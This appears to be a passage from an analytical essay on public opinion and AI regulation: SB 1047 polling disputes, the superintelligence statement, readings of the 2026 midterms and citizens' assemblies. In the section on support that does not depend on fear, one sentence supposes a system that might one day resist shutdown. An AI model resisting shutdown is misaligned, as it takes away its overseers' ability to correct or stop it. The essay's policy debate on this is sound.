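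| The government should ban superintelligence | All of those, plus considered opinion | People who study both sides prefer something milder |

Permission to regulate requires the least from the public. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), the political scientist V. O. Key used the term "permissive consensus" for widespread agreement that leaves a government free to act without pressing it to. He compared public opinion to a system of dikes, which keep policy within certain bounds but let officials choose a course between them. In judging whether the public permits regulation, the number of people who object matters more than the number who care. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI and 9% opposed them. Even if a quarter of all respondents had no opinion and all said "support", the other 61% who said it would still have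 been expressing a real view.

A permissive consensus can end when voters begin to feel a policy's burdens. Scholars of the European Union borrowed Key's phrase to describe the decades when most voters accepted European integration without thinking much about it. Once integration affected currencies and borders, opposition grew and governments began to lose referendums. AI safety standards have so far placed few visible burdens on voters.

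The claim that governments have a duty to prioritise AI requires evidence that voters consider it important relative to other issues, since a legislature that spends more time on AI will have less for health care. The Argument's finding that only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues is a serious obstacle to this claim.

Support for a specific law is harder to establish because people can want regulation without having decided what kind. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the three most popular approaches to advanced AI were heavily regulated development, pharmaceutical-style regulation and software-style regulation. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, whereas a software company can usually release a product and deal with problems later. A legislator can't write both rules into one bill, and the survey doesn't show which one people would give up.

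A ban on superintelligence needs the most evidence. A permanent ban like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill would deny people whatever benefits the technology might have brought. Robert Dahl, another political scientist, set a suitable standard in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), which he called "enlightened understanding". Under this standard, citizens should have adequate and equal opportunities to work out which choice would best serve their interests, within the time the decision allows. Dahl accepted that many people wouldn't take the opportunity. On AI, the opportunity is poor because companies hold much of the relevant evidence, such as test results for unreleased models. A law requiring them to publish it would need only permission, and it would help the public judge stronger measures.

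Public support won't necessarily follow the order of the table. Some voters could have firmer views on a ban, which takes one sentence to explain, than on a liability law, which may take 30 pages. Bryson Gillette found that 30% of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed.

### Rival polls on a Californian bill

In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 both used polls to claim the public's support. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training an AI model to write safety plans. The state's attorney general could have sued if one of these models caused or imminently threatened serious harm after its developer had ignored its plan or fallen short of industry practice.

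The American Prospect reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned a poll in May. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran three more that summer, including *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July and the early-August survey in *Poll*. The opposing result came from Bold Decision. Its memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), names no client, but The American Prospect traced the poll to the California Chamber of Commerce, which publicised the headline result before the full questions were available. In September the AI Policy Institute co-wrote another poll with a critic of AI regulation.

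| Date in 2024 | Who was behind the poll | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 77% | Not given |
| 9 July | AI Policy Institute | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision, promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | 70% | Not given |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, a critic | 62% | 25% |

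The July poll put supporters 39 points ahead, and a month later Bold Decision put opponents 18 points ahead. Each poll questioned about 1,000 people. The AI Policy Institute's published margin of 5.2 points implies that weighting had cost it a good deal of precision (a design effect of about 2.8), so the margin of error on the difference between the two leads is

1.96 × √(2.8 × 0.638 / 1,000 + 0.708 / 1,005) ≈ 0.098

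or about ten points. The leads differed by 57.

Most of this gap must come from the wording. Bold Decision told voters that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that "small startup companies" might be fined tens of millions of dollars for not obeying "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies to leave the state. It gave no argument in favour. Just before this, it had told the same voters that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs. A startup that could spend $100 million training one model would not be small, so the bill described to voters was rather different from Wiener's. A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question used language from the bill.

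In July the AI Policy Institute presented arguments from both sides, including complaints that the bill would create red tape and push companies out of California. But it first described safety tests and liability for developers who failed to take "appropriate precautions", which few people would oppose in principle, and only later mentioned a new agency.

Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, agreed the questions for the September poll in an attempt to settle the matter. A supporter's history of the bill, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, calls this an adversarial collaboration, meaning a study that opponents design together. The wording mentioned audits, a new state board and civil lawsuits. It gave the opponents' case first, that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies,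 and then the supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

That is close to the institute's earlier results, so the institute's wording probably didn't create the majority. The July question mentioned the threat of companies leaving, and 59% were still in favour, so that threat doesn't explain Bold Decision's result. The more likely causes are that Bold Decision's question left out the case for the bill and mentioned fines on small startups.

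Support was rather soft even in the joint poll. When people considered fuller arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they heard which politicians, scientists and companies had taken each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. The lead had shrunk from 37 points to 15, although agreeing with the supporters isn't quite the same as supporting the bill.

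The July poll also suggests that many people had no settled view. While 59% supported the bill, 52% wanted the governor to sign it, and only 47% wanted their own legislators to vote for it, with 38% unsure. Respondents were then asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, apparently without a "not sure" option. Sixty per cent called it just right and 99% gave an answer, although at least a third of those who answered had just said they were unsure whether it should pass. Nearly half (47%) said a legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote.

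Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) records. He then commissioned an expert report, and Wiener introduced a weaker bill based on its recommendations, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The weaker bill became law in 2025. The polls are good evidence that Californians would have accepted SB 1047, but they don't show that Newsom defied an instruction from voters by preferring a weaker bill.

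### Support that doesn't depend on fear

People in the Engagious focus groups backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe: safety tests by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports, an emergency "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres. Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement, in which people accept the same rule for different reasons, "incompletely theorised".

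This kind of agreement makes permission to regulate more secure. A government can require companies to report incidents without first convincing anyone that AI could cause extinction, or worrying that support will collapse if that fear fades. But people's reasons for supporting regulation matter again when officials decide what the tests are for. A parent who wants AI tested because of what chatbots might tell her children hasn't agreed to delay a useful system because it might one day resist shutdown.

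People also like the aims of regulation more than the institutions that would carry it out. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 74% of Californians supported safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities, but only 53% supported the new state division that would check whether companies complied. Among Republicans, the figures were 66% and 36%. In the Engagious groups, conservatives also accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", and a liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Judging by the Californian poll, a politician who treats support for safety measures as support for a new regulator could overstate the regulator's support by about 20 points.

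### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific agreement that the technology would be safe and controllable. The institute used Bryson Gillette's poll to support its case.

The poll classed 64% of Americans as "not bought in" to continued development of superhuman AI under current conditions, 16% as ambiguous and 16% as bought in. The 64% combines the 30% who said "never" with about 34% who would accept superhuman AI once its safety had been confirmed. Both groups could sign the statement, but only the first supports a permanent ban. The "bought in" group included anyone content to leave development to normal business processes. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence therefore seems to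 count about 11% whom his own pollster classed as bought in.

The statement makes unusual use of public opinion by treating consent as something companies need before they build superintelligence. If we accept this, widespread ignorance and nonattitudes don't help the companies, since people who haven't made up their minds haven't agreed to anything. A critic can reply that nobody sought public buy-in for the aeroplane or the internet, and that a society which waited for it would have fewer useful inventions. Supporters can answer that we do require people to get permission before imposing serious risks on others, for example by building a nuclear power station. The disagreement then depends on whether superintelligence is more like the internet or a reactor, which polls can't settle.

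"Strong public buy-in" also has no agreed measure. A referendum in one country would leave out most of the people at risk, and a survey result could shift by tens of points depending on the wording, as happened in California in 2024.

### Reading the 2026 elections

Politicians often treat an election victory as a mandate for their policies. In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), Dahl objected that votes show which candidate people preferred but little about why. A vote for a Democrat in November 2026 could have been about prices, the Iran war, Donald Trump or AI.

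A party can win an election even when most voters prefer its opponent's policy on every issue. In an invented example, five equal groups of voters care about AI, prices and health care. Two groups agree with the Republicans on all three issues. Each of the other three agrees with the Republicans on a different issue and with the Democrats on the remaining two. If people vote for the party they agree with on more issues, the Democrats win by 60% to 40%, yet three of the five groups prefer the Republican policy on each issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Because of it, even a landslide can't establish that a majority supports any particular policy of the winners.

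The real landslide gave Democrats at least 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm calls AI a "newly prominent issue" and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the AI news site Transformer, judges that AI didn't decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* instead attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

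WilmerHale and Hashim are partly describing different things. WilmerHale's evidence is that candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, which shows what politicians thought would win votes. Hashim is writing about what did win them. The polls can support either account, depending on the question:

- Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.
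- An NBC News poll in October found that 3% considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports.
- In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*.

The 56% in the exit poll may not measure concern about AI itself. Reason describes the question as being about AI data centres, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Someone can vote mainly on the cost of living and still call data centres a major factor, particularly if she blames them for her electricity bill. WilmerHale lists the candidates' themes as job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots.

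Ballot measures are much better evidence, because people voted on the policy itself. Mills reports that the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local contests, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejecting 13 that would have helped it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes. The results amount to a mandate on data centres in those places. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, was wary of extending it to the whole country, since some areas want the investment.

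Campaign groups made larger claims. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Public First, an American pro-regulation group separate from the London pollster of the same name, calls the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But by Gage's figures, groups pressing for safety or tighter control of AI spent $44.4 million, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Hashim notes that the industry's main network, Leading the Future, fought only one competitive race. Its defeat there, in a year when Republicans were losing almost everywhere, is weak evidence of what voters think about AI.

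The election result also doesn't settle which law Congress should pass. Trahan is a co-author of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, and Hashim expects Congress to pass something stronger, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The claim that voters backed guardrails fits both equally well. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide because it won "with little consensus". Voters also hadn't clearly chosen the Democrats for their AI policy. In NBC's March poll, reported by The Washington Times, 20% thought Republicans were better on AI, 19% preferred Democrats and 33% thought neither was good enough.

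A mistaken belief in a mandate can still change the law. *Mandate Politics* (2006), by Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson, found that after a few American elections, including those of 1980 and 1994, members of Congress believed that voters had sent a message and changed how they voted, though the effect wore off within months. If the new Congress believes, rightly or wrongly, that 2026 was such an election, supporters of AI legislation have a reason to act quickly.

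### Acting without a mandate

A government can also argue that it doesn't need a public mandate. Regulators set aircraft inspection rules for metal fatigue without polling the public. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment, and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. On this view, legislators should ask whether the experts' warnings are credible and treat polls mainly as reassurance that voters won't object.

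The size of the possible loss strengthens the argument. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.1%, about what the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study gave for a somewhat wider kind of catastrophe. For a country of 340 million people, that is equivalent to

0.001 × 340,000,000 = 340,000

expected deaths. A law that cut the risk by a tenth would save 34,000 expected lives, nearly as many as Americans lose on the roads in a year. A legislator could reasonably support such a law even if most voters had never thought about the subject. And if she turned out to be wrong, a later Congress could repeal it, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction.

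The weak point is the assumption that the law would cut the risk by a tenth. Experts agree about metal fatigue and know that inspections work, but their estimates of extinction risk differ by more than a hundredfold, and they have no record of which laws reduce it. Calculating expected deaths can also justify almost anything when the possible loss is so large, since even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Restrictions can also cause harm, some of it permanent, by delaying a treatment or leaving a country dependent on a rival's technology.

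Laws that require sacrifices need public consent for a practical reason as well as a moral one. In December 2018 the French government cancelled a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests by the "yellow vests", although most French people were worried about climate change. The government had mistaken public support for acting on the climate for consent to a higher fuel tax. A ban on superintelligence would have to last through several elections while companies and other governments tested it. If support fell from 68% to 43% once people heard what they might lose, opponents of the ban would soon find out.

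It therefore seems reasonable to ask for more consent as a measure becomes more burdensome and harder to reverse. Compulsory testing and incident reports place little burden on most people, and a government can justify them on expert evidence if the public tolerates them. A halt with an expiry date would need a stronger case, and legislators would have to seek consent again to renew it. A permanent ban should need public support that lasts after people have heard the case against it. A serious weakness of this approach is that it takes time. If Coxon is right that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a government that moves in stages may act too late. But if a government can skip stages whenever someone credible predicts disaster, its emergency powers have no limit, so the evidence for urgency has to be strong enough to persuade people who don't already share the fear.

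A less demanding use of polls in this argument is to show that a government lacks support for *preventing* regulation. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. It uses this and a similar poll to argue that Donald Trump's order against state AI laws defied the will of voters. The polls are reasonable evidence that people didn't want to stop states from passing AI laws, though they don't identify which laws states should pass.

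### Lafont's objection to citizens' assemblies

If ordinary polls are too weak to justify a ban, a government might leave the decision to an assembly or a deliberative poll. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues against this in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She thinks everyone else would have to defer blindly to a few hundred people whom they didn't choose and can't remove, and whose discussions they haven't followed.

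A representative sample doesn't solve the problem. The lottery selects members who resemble the public, but deliberation is meant to change their minds, and if it succeeds, their views no longer match the public's. Suppose a South Korean who opposed the Shin-Kori reactors in 2017 learned that 59.5% of participants had ended up in favour. She would know that some people like her changed sides and others didn't, but not which group she would have joined or whether their reasons would have convinced her. If the government simply imposed the result, she would have to obey a law she still thought was wrong.

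Hélène Landemore, whose proposal for an assembly on the pace of AI was discussed earlier, defends giving such bodies real power in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that we already obey legislatures whose debates we rarely follow, and that elections tend to select people who are richer and better connected than their voters, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of taking part. Lafont can answer that voters can vote out a legislator who ignores them, but an assembly disbands before anyone feels the effects of its decision.

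Another reply is that deference needn't be blind. The political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil have argued that people can use an assembly as a trusted source of information. In Oregon, panels of citizens have studied ballot measures and written a page of findings for the official voters' pamphlet before the public vote. Ireland held a citizens' assembly on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and in the referendum that followed, about two-thirds voted to remove the constitutional ban. Lafont does not object to assemblies that start or inform a public debate in this way. The United States has no national referendums, so the equivalent there would be an assembly whose findings Congress had to debate before voting.

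Time is again the difficulty. Lafont wants the whole public to be persuaded, which took decades on abortion. Dahl's standard is easier to meet, because it requires only the understanding that people can reach before a decision is due. If a government really had only a year to decide on superintelligence, an assembly followed by a public debate in Congress might be the best option, and the resulting decision would still be better informed than one based on raw opinion.

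The choice of question can also reduce how much members defer to experts. Xiyue proposes that assemblies set limits on emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly in an emergency without inventing their own powers. For AI, members could decide how strong the evidence of danger must be before an official may order a company to stop training a model, how long the order may last and who must approve an extension. They could also meet afterwards to judge whether officials had kept to the limits. These are questions about acceptable risk and the use of power, so an engineer's opinion on them deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

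Members would also need to know what happened to their recommendations. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes a common criticism of such exercises, that the official response to citizens' recommendations is obscure or never comes. A government that asked an assembly to set emergency limits could promise beforehand to put each limit to a vote in the legislature and to publish its reasons for opposing any of them. People who hadn't taken part could then compare the government's reasons with the assembly's, and vote out the legislators if they preferred the assembly's.
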